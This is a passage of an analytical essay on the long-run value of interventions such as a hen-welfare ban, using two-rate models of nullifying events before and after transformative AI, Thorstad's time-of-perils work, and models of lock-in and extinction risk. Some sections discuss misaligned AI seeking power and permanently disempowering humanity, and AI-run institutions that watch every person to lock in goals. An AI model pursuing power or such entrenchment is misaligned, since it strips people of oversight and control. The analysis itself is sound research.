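| 10⁻² | 0.8 | 17.5 | 5% | 17.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 83.3 | 100 | 83% | 69.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 8,333 | 8,350 | 99.8% | 99.6 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 833,333 | 833,350 | 99.998% | 100 |

At a rate of 10⁻², the world is no more stable after the arrival than before it, and leaving out the ban's benefits after the arrival would understate its value by only 5%. At 10⁻⁴, leaving them out would understate it by five-sixths. At even lower rates, the benefits to hens before the arrival hardly affect the total.

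The two terms are equal when

r1 = q × λ × v1/v0,

which is 0.0005 in the example, or one nullifying event every 2,000 years. Below this rate, most of the ban's value comes after the arrival, and the total becomes nearly proportional to 1/r1. With λ at 0.029, as the LEAP median implies, the two terms are equal at 0.00029. With λ at 0.61, as in Lifland and colleagues' forecast, they are equal at 0.0061. People who expect AI soon should therefore pay attention to the period after the arrival even if they expect the world to be only slightly more stable then. This is mostly because an early arrival leaves so little time for benefits beforehand.

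The bottom row is somewhat suspect because a rate of 10⁻⁸ means that, if the ban's effect survives the arrival, today's vote keeps affecting how hens live for 100 million years on average. Anyone who finds this absurd can choose a higher r1 or limit how long the effect can last. The 10,000-year limit narrows the range of totals from 17.5–833,350 to 17.5–100, and almost all of the remaining variation comes from rates above 10⁻⁵.

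### How the rate changes which intervention is best

Consider three interventions that cost the same, again with invented numbers and with r0 = 0.01 and λ = 0.05:

- A relieves pain immediately. It produces 1,000 units of value at once and then nothing.
- B is a law that produces 50 units a year. Its carry-over q is 0.001, and whatever survives the arrival is still worth 50 units a year.
- C is a promise about how future AI systems will treat animals. It produces nothing before the arrival. If it still makes a difference at that point, it has a 10⁻⁴ chance of producing 1,000 units a year from then on.

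A's value doesn't depend on AI. B yields an expected 50/0.06 = 833 units before the arrival. The probability that AI arrives before a nullifying event is 0.833, so the post-arrival term is 0.833 × 0.001 × 50/r1 for B and 0.833 × 0.0001 × 1,000/r1 for C.

| Post-arrival rate (r1) | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1,000 | 838 | 8 | A |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 875 | 83 | A |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 | 1,250 | 833 | B |
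| 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 5,000 | 8,333 | C |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 42,500 | 83,333 | C |

A is the best choice if r1 is above 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, B if it is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, and C if it is lower. Three donors could therefore agree about what each intervention does before AI arrives and about its chance of surviving the arrival, yet choose differently. A donor who expects nullifying events every 1,000 years afterwards would choose A, one who expects them every 10,000 years would choose B, and one who expects them every 100,000 years would choose C.

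The donors don't need a precise estimate of r1 to choose well. Once they are confident that it is below 5 × 10⁻⁵, C stays ahead however low the rate is. Its relative lead over B levels off, because C is never worth more than twice as much as B. This limit comes from multiplying each carry-over by the yearly value after the arrival, which gives 0.1 for C and 0.05 for B. Donors who are sure that r1 is very low and want to compare B and C more carefully should study how likely the law and the promise are to survive the arrival and how much good they would do afterwards.

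C also has only about a 1 in 12,000 chance of ever producing anything. A lower r1 increases the benefits if C succeeds, but not the chance that it does. A donor unwilling to stake everything on such a small probability might prefer A or B even at a rate of 10⁻⁶.

The ranking also depends on the arrival date. At the LEAP panel's λ of 0.029, the law (B) has longer to work and is worth 1,282 units before the arrival alone, so A is never the best choice. B is best at post-arrival rates above 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, and C is best below that. At Lifland and colleagues' λ of 0.61, the law is worth 81 units before the arrival and is never the best choice. A is best at post-arrival rates above about 10⁻⁴, and C is best below that. The best choice for a donor who expects transformative AI within a year or two is therefore either to help animals immediately or to try to influence what happens after AI arrives.

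## Extinction risk and the time of perils

The best-developed published model with two rates is about human extinction, which is also a negative nullifying event in Tarsney's working example. Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised the basic, single-rate version. Thorstad built on their work in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and his revised paper, *High risk, low reward*, appeared in 2023.

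Thorstad argues that a high existential risk weakens the case for reducing it, unless the risk will soon fall. He is responding to the many people who believe both that the risk is very high (Ord, for example, puts it at one in six by 2100) and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. The first belief seems to support the second, since a likely disaster usually deserves more attention than an unlikely one.

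### The same risk in every century

In the basic model, every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction. In Tarsney's terms, there are no positive nullifying events, because nobody takes humanity's place.

The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

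v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth 4v, and at 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks as they were. Its value follows in three steps:

1. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. If humanity survives, it gains this century's value, v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these make v/r.
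3. The action is therefore worth f × r × v/r = f × v.

The value of reducing this century's risk r by a given fraction does not depend on the size of r. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and even eliminating it is worth only one century. When the risk is higher, reducing it by the same fraction removes more danger, but the future this saves is proportionally shorter.

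A century of life for everyone is still worth a great deal, but most actions reduce extinction risk by only a tiny fraction. Thorstad gives the example of an action that reduces it by a trillionth. If eight billion people are alive throughout the century, that reduction is worth about ten months of one person's life, so lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

Thorstad then tries to preserve the astronomical value of reducing risk without assuming that risk will later fall. Measuring the reduction in percentage points weakens the pessimist's case, because a one-point reduction is worth less when the initial risk is higher. Going from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, compared with 0.5v for going from 2% to 1%.

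Actions with longer effects add less value than one might expect. Removing all risk for the next ten centuries adds exactly ten centuries' worth of value. Permanently cutting the risk per century by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds only five-ninths of a century's worth.

If later centuries are worth more than this one, the action becomes more valuable, but mainly for optimists. These are Thorstad's values for a 10% cut in this century's risk, with the constant case added for comparison:

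| Value of the nth century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| v (constant) | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| n × v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| n² × v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| n³ × v | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth needs time, and a civilisation that faces a 20% risk every century is unlikely to have much of it.

### A danger that ends

The time of perils hypothesis gives the pessimist a way out. Let the risk be r for N centuries, counting this one, and a much lower rₗ in every century after that. The same action is then worth

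f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − rₗ)/rₗ.

The first term is the value gained during the dangerous centuries, which cannot exceed f × v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future.

If r = 20%, N = 2 and f = 10%, the action raises the chance of surviving this century by two percentage points. In the cases where it makes the difference, humanity gains this century, worth v, and has an 80% chance of surviving the next, which adds another v and leads to the safe future. If the later risk is 1% per century, the safe future is worth 99v, and the action is worth 0.02 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8 × 99) × v = 1.62v.

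| Later risk per century | Approximate yearly rate | Value of the future after the danger | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no fall) | 0.0022 | 4v | 0.1v |
| 1% | 10⁻⁴ | 99v | 1.6v |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁵ | 999v | 16v |
| 0.01% | 10⁻⁶ | 9,999v | 160v |
| 0.0001% | 10⁻⁸ | 999,999v | 16,000v |

Thorstad gives the results for 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and the last row extends his calculation. (Both versions of his paper include a sentence that gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1%, but 160v is the value for 0.01% in his table and formula.) A fall to 1% per century multiplies the action's value by 16, which is far from astronomical. Each further tenfold fall in risk multiplies the value by ten.

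The dangerous period must also be short. At a later risk of 0.01%, the action is worth 160v if the danger lasts two centuries, 82v for five, 27v for ten, 3v for twenty and 0.1v for fifty. *High risk, low reward* compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, that person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

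Thorstad concludes that a very high value is hard to defend if the later risk is near 1% per century or if the danger lasts for about 50 centuries. The limit on duration depends on how low the later risk is. Ten more centuries of danger at 20% risk per century reduce the chance of reaching safety by a factor of about nine, which a ninefold reduction in the later risk would offset. If the later risk were one in a billion per century, a figure that would itself need to be justified, the action would be worth about 360v even with 50 dangerous centuries.

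A short time of perils also reverses Thorstad's point about pessimism. If the danger lasts two centuries, the action is worth about eight times as much at a present risk of 20% as at 2%, because there is more risk to remove and humanity still has a good chance of reaching safety. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the action is worth just over a fifth as much at 20% as at 2%. If the later risk is low and held fixed, the value peaks when the present risk is about 1/N, where N is the number of centuries the danger lasts. Pessimists therefore have the strongest case for reducing risk if they also think the danger will be brief.

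Thorstad's formula for the value of the whole future is a century-by-century version of the two-rate formula for a known arrival date, with the carry-over q set to 1. A known date and full carry-over are both unrealistic assumptions if the switch between rates is the arrival of transformative AI.

Here too, an early switch matters less than a low later rate. With a later risk of 1%, the action's value would rise from 1.6v to 2v if the danger ended after this century. Reducing the later risk to 0.01% would multiply the action's value by a hundred.

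Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, economic growth or space settlement will bring the fall in risk that pessimists need. He leaves out AI, saying in a footnote that it raises too many questions for one paper.

### Aligned AI as the way out

David Bernard of the research organisation Rethink Priorities examines that case in *Charting the precipice*. He discusses a view he considers fairly common among people who worry about AI. On this view, the main present danger is misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If people build and deploy aligned AI instead, it will remove the other dangers too, and a very long and valuable future will follow.

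Bernard breaks this view down into 18 premises in four groups. The last column shows which part of the two-rate model each group affects:

| Group | Premises | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high now | 1. AI that can plan and understands its strategic situation becomes possible and affordable. 2. People have strong incentives to deploy it. 3. Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. 4. Some misaligned AI is deployed and seeks power. 5. Some such AI permanently disempowers humanity. 6. Other risks matter but do not make extinction certain before aligned AI exists. | r0 and q |
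| Risk becomes very low | 7. Aligned AI can solve the other existential risks. 8. It also removes the risk from misaligned AI. 9. It stays aligned indefinitely. 10. No bad actors ever control AI that does what its developers intend. 11. There are no unknown dangers. | r1 |
| The future is large and good | 12. Aligned AI produces a lot of value. 13. The lives of humans and their descendants are good. 14. The lives of animals are not too bad. 15. Digital minds matter morally and do not fare too badly. 16. Humanity meets no aliens. | v1, and r1 in the case of aliens |
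| Morality | 17. The value of the world is the sum of the value in individual lives. 18. Future lives count almost in full. | How to add up the value |

The first five come from Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. For the sixth, Bernard cites Ord's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which are roughly 10% from misaligned AI and 3% each from engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers of human origin.

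The second group has to produce the fall in risk that Thorstad's formula requires. Bernard doubts that even very capable AI could prevent a supervolcanic eruption or a gamma-ray burst, and he thinks wars between great powers might be even harder to prevent. AI could make such wars more likely by speeding up an arms race. Protecting against misaligned AI might also require people to give up freedoms they want to keep.

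Two of these premises are better understood as rates than as true-or-false statements. If the yearly chance that AI drifts from its goals or falls into the wrong hands is one in 10,000, and either would end civilisation, then r1 is at least 10⁻⁴, however well the AI handles everything else. An AI that is very likely to stay aligned for a century may still not be safe enough for civilisation to last millions of years.

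Bernard doesn't assign probabilities to individual premises, because he thinks the research doesn't yet justify them, but he thinks it reasonable to give the whole view a low probability. He writes that anyone who bases the case for reducing existential risk on this view alone would have to accept decisions driven by a probability of less than 1%. In a footnote, he calculates that if all 18 premises are necessary and independent, a probability of 50% for each gives 0.00038% for the whole view, and 75% for each gives 0.56%.

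The result is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each premise. A probability of 90% for each gives 15%. Bernard points out that the premises are also related. An AI that can solve the other existential risks, for instance, is more likely to be able to stop a misaligned rival. If the five premises about falling risk were either all true, with a probability of 75%, or all false, the result would be 1.8% instead of 0.56%.

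Bernard also warns of the "multiple stage fallacy". Dividing a claim into many steps and giving each a moderate probability can make almost anything look unlikely, especially if one forgets that each probability should assume the earlier steps are true. Bernard does not claim that all 18 premises are necessary, and he calls the list a starting point for research.

The figure of less than 1% is in one respect too low for the two-rate model, because it covers the whole argument that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable, including its claims about animals, digital minds and ethics. Whether r1 is very low depends mainly on the second group of premises. The probability that five independent premises all hold is 24% if each has a probability of 75%, and 3% if each has a probability of 50%. The risk could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, which Bernard leaves for others to study.

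Supporters of the view don't have to think it likely. Bernard notes that even a 10% chance that it is true could give work on existential risk a higher expected value than other causes, because so many future lives are at stake.

### Twenty possible futures

Centuries are too coarse a unit for a change that might come in two years or in 24. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's companion report for Rethink Priorities, rebuilds the model in years and compares the expected value of the future with and without an action that reduces the risk.

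In one example, the yearly risk of extinction is 0.2229% for the first century, or 20% over the whole century, and 0.01% after that. The example covers 10,000 years. Without any action, the future is worth 5,116.5 years of a world like today's. Halving the risk for the next five years raises this to 5,145.2, a gain of about 28.6 years.

The action's value is so much greater than its five years suggest because its main effect outlasts it. It raises the chance of being alive at the end of the five years by about 0.56%, and so adds about 0.56% to the value of nearly everything that follows. If the risk never fell, there would be much less to add to, and the same action would be worth only about 2.5 years. (A footnote suggests that stopping at 10,000 years makes little difference. In fact, the same formula gives about 45 years without the cut-off.)

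The main study combines four paths for the risk with five for the yearly value, which makes 20 scenarios. The risk stays constant, falls once after a time of perils, decays gradually, or passes through two "great filters". A great filter is a period of unusually high risk that a civilisation must survive, so a time of perils is a single great filter. The yearly value stays constant, grows in proportion to time, its square or its cube, or follows a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a cap.

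For each scenario, Muñoz Morán estimates the value of an action that removes one ten-thousandth of the existing risk. These estimates are for a reduction that lasts five years. They are measured in years of the present world's value, where one year is about eight billion people living at 0.85 QALYs each.

| Risk path | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
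|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decay | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The top left figure matches the basic model, since one ten-thousandth of five years is 0.0005 years, or a little over four hours. A time of perils multiplies this figure by about 18. With cubic growth, a time of perils multiplies the action's value by about 160,000, because most of the growth comes long after the dangerous century. Gradual decay barely raises the value, because at the speed Muñoz Morán chose, the risk falls too slowly to make the future much longer.

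The timing of growth matters as well as its final size. Under constant risk, logistic growth makes the action over 500 times as valuable as cubic growth does, because much of the value arrives before extinction is likely. With a time of perils, cubic growth makes the action about six times as valuable as logistic growth does, because humanity has time to grow past the logistic cap.

In these scenarios, a second filter (one more dangerous period after AI) reduces the action's value by less than a fifth. The size of the reduction depends on how dangerous the filter is, because value after the filter is proportional to the chance of surviving it. A filter with a 90% chance of destroying civilisation would remove 90% of that later value.

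Muñoz Morán also varies how long the action reduces the risk, from one year to 2,000. He calls this duration "persistence", a word Tarsney uses in a different sense. With constant value and a time of perils, extending the reduction from one year to 50 makes the action 50 times as valuable. Extending it from 50 years to 500 only slightly more than doubles the action's value, because most of the danger is over after a century. The two-filter scenarios are an exception, because a reduction that lasts 2,000 years also protects humanity during the second filter and so is worth more than it is with a single time of perils.

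Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions reduce risk substantially for more than 50 years. Political or technological change may weaken their effects, and somebody else may eventually do the same thing. He leaves the question of how to count an action that another group would have taken anyway to later work.

Some statements in the text overstate the range of results. According to the text, if there is a time of perils, the action is worth 11 million times as much under cubic growth as under constant value, but the table gives about six million. The text also gives two billion years as the highest value for reductions of up to 50 years, but the table gives 546,000. The corrected range still spans more than nine orders of magnitude, from 0.0001 to 546,000 years.

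All the scenarios assume that the future has positive value, so they cannot represent a world in which Bernard's premises about human, animal or digital lives are false. In such a world, a low later risk could make preventing extinction harmful. If each century after the danger were worth −v instead of v in Thorstad's example with a later risk of 1%, the action would be worth about −1.5v, and a lower later risk would make that value more negative.

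Muñoz Morán warns against relying on any single estimate, because there is so little data to fit the model to. He also leaves out catastrophes that damage civilisation without ending it.

### The risk that never goes away

In all 20 scenarios, the value of the future is finite even if the universe lasts forever. Muñoz Morán proves this by comparing each year's contribution to the total with the previous year's. If the yearly risk settles at some positive level, the chance of survival eventually shrinks by a fixed percentage every year. Value that grows as a power of time grows by a smaller percentage each year, so the yearly contributions eventually shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The proof fails if the risk falls to zero or if value grows exponentially without a cap.

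In the time of perils scenarios, the risk settles at a floor of 1 in 10,000 a year. Critics object that this practically rules out a long-lived civilisation. The chance of surviving a million years at that rate is 0.9999 to the power of one million, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A civilisation that had already lasted two million years would have the same chance of lasting another million, even though its record would suggest that it was extremely hard to destroy.

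One reply is that the floor doesn't look pessimistic over shorter periods, since it gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each century. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 1% risk per century from a 0.01% risk in a world after transformative AI. In his worked example, Muñoz Morán says he chose the later risk "for no particular reason", and readers can change it in the code he published with the report.

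This reply supports the method but not the default results. A floor of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1% per century, the level at which Thorstad considers a very high value hard to defend. At 0.01% per century, a civilisation has a 37% chance of lasting a million years after the danger ends, and at 0.0001% it has a 99% chance. Lowering the floor from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million a year would make the five-year action about a hundred times as valuable if yearly value is constant. With cubic growth, the fourth-power rule gives a factor of about a hundred million, which would raise the action's value from 54,600 years to more than five trillion if nothing else limited growth.

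The later risk could also keep falling. Suppose it starts at 1 in 10,000 a year after the time of perils and halves every thousand years. The risk from then on adds up to about 0.14, so humanity would have an 87% chance of never going extinct. The expected total value would then be limited only by how long habitable places last, even if the value of each year stayed constant.

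## Arguments about how stable the world would be after AI

Muñoz Morán's floor of 1 in 10,000 a year is a placeholder, but other writers give reasons to expect a much lower or much higher rate of nullifying events after transformative AI arrives. Those who expect a low rate mostly argue from what AI would make technically possible, while those who doubt it mostly argue from the record of earlier technologies.

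Some of these arguments concern the survival of civilisation, and others concern laws, institutions or values. Extinction would end the hen ban's effect, so the ban's r1 is at least the yearly risk of extinction. But the ban could also stop mattering in many ways that don't involve extinction.

### Institutions that could last a million years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, give the most detailed case for a very low rate of nullifying events. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could use such AI to record almost any set of goals precisely and build institutions that pursue those goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

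Recording the goals is the easiest part. Nobody can tell what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral problem that a new technology raises, because they wrote down too little. A stored mind, either a digital copy of a human brain or a purpose-built AI, could answer such questions. Keeping many copies in different places would protect it against accidents. If each of ten sites has an independent 1% chance of burning down in any year, and the operators rebuild lost sites every January, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack would then be a serious threat.

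Acting on the goals is harder because an AI has to learn about the world, and its goals may change as it learns. For important decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting up several fresh copies of the original mind, briefing each one differently, and comparing their answers. Other AIs would supervise the ones doing everyday work and often reset them to an earlier state. If this were not enough, the people or AIs in charge could forbid the ideas that cause trouble, or even stop philosophical and technological progress.

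The institution also has to survive its enemies. The assumption here is that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then assign an AI to watch every person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and AI could make the world far richer.

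Earlier attempts at permanent rule failed for reasons that may not apply after AI. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Other regimes ended when soldiers changed sides or a successor had different ideas, and AI systems that neither defect nor die would remove both problems. The evidence on succession is mixed, however, since Anders Sandberg's analysis indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

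*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar case. It adds that automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on far fewer supporters, and that explosive growth might make a world government more likely.

What yearly rate does all this imply? Finnveden and colleagues say that the institution would last "with high probability", without giving a number. If that means 90%, an institution that lasts a million years fails at a rate of about 10⁻⁷ a year, and one that lasts a trillion years at about 10⁻¹³. Their evidence on outside threats fits the first figure better than the second:

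- They cite Ord's estimate of the existential risk from natural disasters, 1 in 10,000 this century, which is 10⁻⁶ a year. That is the risk to today's humans, who would starve if dust blocked the sunlight for years. An AI civilisation with nuclear power or stored energy would not, so its risk should be lower.
- A meeting with aliens is probably billions of years away, which suggests a rate of around 10⁻⁹ or less.

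If the hen ban's r1 were 10⁻⁷, with everything else as in the original example, the ban would be worth 83,350 years of benefits instead of 100.

### From feasible to expected

Finnveden and colleagues mostly claim that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build them. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation that had stopped changing could achieve it. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society could more likely than not remain stable for a trillion years, and they think their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. These are probabilities that lasting stability is possible, so a rate of 10⁻⁷ is an estimate of how low r1 could be if powerful people wanted it low and succeeded.

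They briefly discuss whether people would want this stability. Some dictators have wanted lasting influence, and many groups would agree that certain weapons must never be used. A rich society could also afford stability. They see disagreement between the major powers as a bigger obstacle than cost, though rivals might build AI systems to enforce a compromise that none of them could later break.

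They add that if the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. This is a good reason to expect stability at some point, but a weaker reason to expect today's actions to still matter then. Suppose that after AI arrives, nullifying events continue at 1% a year, and the world has a 0.1% chance each year of becoming stable. It will almost certainly become stable within 10,000 years, but the hen ban's effect has only a 9% chance (0.001/0.011) of lasting until it does. Delayed stability therefore greatly reduces the ban's q.

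The institution might also preserve something other than the feature in question. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to have institutions that resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A constitution of this kind might last a million years while farming laws changed after every election. The constitution's r1 would be 10⁻⁷, but the r1 of the hen ban could still be 10⁻².

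They think that failure to control AI would be more likely to leave misaligned AI systems ruling the world than to bring back ordinary politics. Such a regime might be just as stable, but today's hen ban would probably make no difference to it.

### Why the danger might not fall

People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Thorstad points out that future technologies will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Tarsney's observation that a century ago hardly anyone foresaw today's dangers supports this. If a dangerous new technology appears every 50 years and each has a 5% chance of ending civilisation, the rate is 0.1% a year for as long as such discoveries continue.

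Ord's estimate of a one in six risk this century corresponds to about 0.18% a year. If that rate never fell, civilisation would last another 550 years on average. Someone who expects an r1 of 10⁻⁶ for the survival of civilisation has to explain why the rate would fall by a factor of about 1,800.

Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser by acquiring virtues such as unity and patience. Thorstad objects that this account lacks detail, and tries to estimate how much these virtues could reduce the risk. If a country with 5% of the world's people joined a world government that cared about everybody, the new government would have 20 times as many people to protect, and so at most 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk. For India and China, which each have over 15% of the world's people, the factor would be below seven. Even if the risk itself fell by a factor of 20, a risk of 20% per century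 would only fall to about 1%, or 10⁻⁴ a year. Thorstad also expects voters to reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

Settling other planets would mainly protect people against natural disasters. Ord estimates that the risk of existential catastrophe this century is 1 in 10,000 from natural disasters and one in six in total. Eliminating the natural risk would lower the total yearly rate of 0.18% by only 0.0001 percentage points.

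These objections are strong against the mechanisms Thorstad considers, but he leaves AI aside, and an institution run by AI could avoid some of them. For instance, it would not depend on patient voters if its designers had built long-term goals into it. It could also prevent new dangers by controlling research. Such control would require the kind of dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, so anyone who thinks one unlikely should take Thorstad's case for a persistently high rate seriously.

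New dangers might also stop appearing because little remains to be discovered. Finnveden and colleagues call this stage "technological maturity". Nobody knows how soon it would come after AI arrives.

### If AI speeds up change

If nullifying events are a by-product of social and technological change, and AI makes that change ten times faster, their yearly rate rises tenfold. The hen ban's r1 would be 0.1 instead of 0.01. A difference that survived AI's arrival would last only ten more years on average, and the post-arrival term would be 0.08.

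Finnveden and colleagues describe a version of this argument. Wars and shifts of power result largely from social processes and technological progress. AI that thinks much faster than people would speed up both, so a single year could contain a lot of turmoil.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats the danger of having an AI model in use as a state risk, which builds up with time, and the danger of developing a more capable one as a step risk, which comes with each advance. Faster progress therefore raises only the yearly step risk. If each accounts for half of a 1% yearly rate, progress at ten times the speed raises the total to 5.5%, rather than the 10% it would reach if both risks grew with speed.

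The higher rate may also be temporary. If each new development carries a fixed risk, faster change shortens the time to technological maturity, and the accumulated hazard stays the same. That hazard lowers q but does not determine how stable the world would be afterwards.

Turmoil could even lead to stability. Finnveden and colleagues argue that people who wanted to keep their power, or just to live out their natural lives in safety, might have to make society far more stable than it would otherwise be. Once they had set up enforceable treaties and constant checks on important AI systems, making society even more stable might take little extra effort.

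*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers worlds in which transformative AI does nothing to reduce existential risk and the hazard depends on how rich people are. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. Growth that is ten times faster then makes the hazard rise ten times as fast, without limit, rather than multiplying it by ten at once. In another version, the hazard approaches a maximum. If growth brings it there quickly, the result is much like the two-rate model, with the maximum as r1.

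Rates during the transition can be too high to hold in the long run. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which developing AI at full speed brings a 75% risk of catastrophe within 18 months. This is an accumulated hazard of 1.39, or 0.92 a year. The AI Futures Project also gives the example of capping existential risk at 1% per company per month. With only one company, this cap allows a 26% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. If the risk stayed at the cap permanently, civilisation would last about eight years on average.

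The rate can also fall in Gan's model, because safety research produces knowledge that protects every later AI model. In the scenario, a laboratory that devotes all its computing power to safety research can halve the hazard every 2.9 months. At that pace, reducing it from 12% a year to 10⁻⁴ takes about ten halvings, or two and a half years. But Gan fitted the pace to the AI Futures Project's judgements, and stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The tenth halving might also be much harder than the first. The model covers only the loss of control over AI.

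### When people can afford safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect risk to rise at first and then fall. Aschenbrenner wrote an early version alone, and Thorstad's criticisms are aimed at that draft. In the version of December 2024, the yearly risk of a man-made existential catastrophe is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy, and δ̄ sets the overall level of risk. People give up the remaining share, 1 − x, for safety, perhaps by banning a profitable but dangerous process. In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, and halving x divides the risk by four. If people double their technology and use the whole gain for safety, they consume as much as before and face half the risk.

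An ideal planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future they could lose is less valuable, so the planner accepts the growing risk. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more. Eventually the planner spends enough on safety for the risk to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

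In the simulation, technology grows by 2% a year and the risk today is 0.1% a year. It peaks at about 0.17% some 25 years from now. In the long run, it shrinks at the rate

g × (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1),

where g is the growth rate of technology and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a γ of 1.5, this is 0.4% a year. The risk would therefore take about 700 years from its peak to reach 10⁻⁴ a year, and 1,900 years to reach 10⁻⁶. Humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

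Faster growth raises the chance of survival in this model because the danger depends on the level of technology. In the speed argument, the danger depends on the rate of change, so faster growth has the opposite effect. If technology grew ten times as fast from now on, the risk in this model would eventually shrink by 4% a year and reach 10⁻⁴ about 70 years after its peak. The accumulated risk would be at most a tenth as large, which would raise the chance of survival to at least 96%.

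The hopeful result depends on β being larger than α. Otherwise people could not reduce the risk while keeping their consumption constant, and avoiding catastrophe would require consumption to fall to zero. It also depends on γ being above 1. The following table uses their formulas and the other values from the simulation:

| γ | Yearly risk in the long run | Chance of never suffering a catastrophe |
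|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Shrinks by 0.4% of itself each year | 65% |
| 1 | Falls to about 0.1% after 1,000 years and 0.01% after 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% | 0 |

If γ is above 1, even unlimited consumption can raise a person's welfare only to a certain level, so at some point more safety is worth more than further consumption. If γ is below 1, extra consumption stays valuable enough that the planner accepts a permanent risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* has a similar threshold at 1, above which its planner tolerates very little existential risk however much AI speeds up growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner based their central estimate of 1.5 on research into how people save and spend, but that research concerns ordinary incomes, not the wealth that transformative AI might create.

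One of Thorstad's objections to the early draft is that it treats consumption as the source of existential risk, although most people who worry about engineered pathogens or misaligned AI blame technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider their newer model robust to his criticism. It does answer this objection, because its formula makes risk rise directly with technology.

The formula doesn't account for Ord's point that safety measures can be dangerous themselves, because it assumes that giving up consumption for safety always reduces the risk. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth, and Ord thinks developing such systems would be a bad idea.

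Relying on a planner is a further weakness. *High risk, low reward* argues that each country would rather leave the cost of global safety to others, and that short election cycles discourage politicians from protecting the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that sufficiently extreme policy failures could reverse their conclusion. They are also more qualified in the abstract of their December 2025 version, where they write that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", and that consumption and safety do not conflict below that rate. This leaves open whether the explosive growth that some people expect from AI would exceed it.

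The hen ban's effect might not last even if the risk of extinction were low. In this model, the risk keeps falling only if technology keeps improving, and new technologies also change values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that farming made people more accepting of hierarchy, and that the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Continued progress could therefore make extinction very unlikely while people kept revising their laws.

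Stopping technological progress would help to preserve laws, but it would also stop the risk of existential catastrophe from falling. If progress stopped with the risk at 10⁻⁶ a year, a catastrophe would eventually be certain, though it would take a million years on average. A hen ban could do a great deal of good in that time, but an institution meant to last a trillion years would need the risk to be much lower before progress stopped.

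### Upheavals after the first

Even a stable world might suffer occasional upheavals. Let these occur at a yearly rate μ, and let each preserve a share q2 of whatever difference remains. Ordinary nullifying events reduce the expected difference at the rate r1, and upheavals reduce it at the rate μ(1 − q2). The effective post-arrival rate is therefore

r1 + μ(1 − q2).

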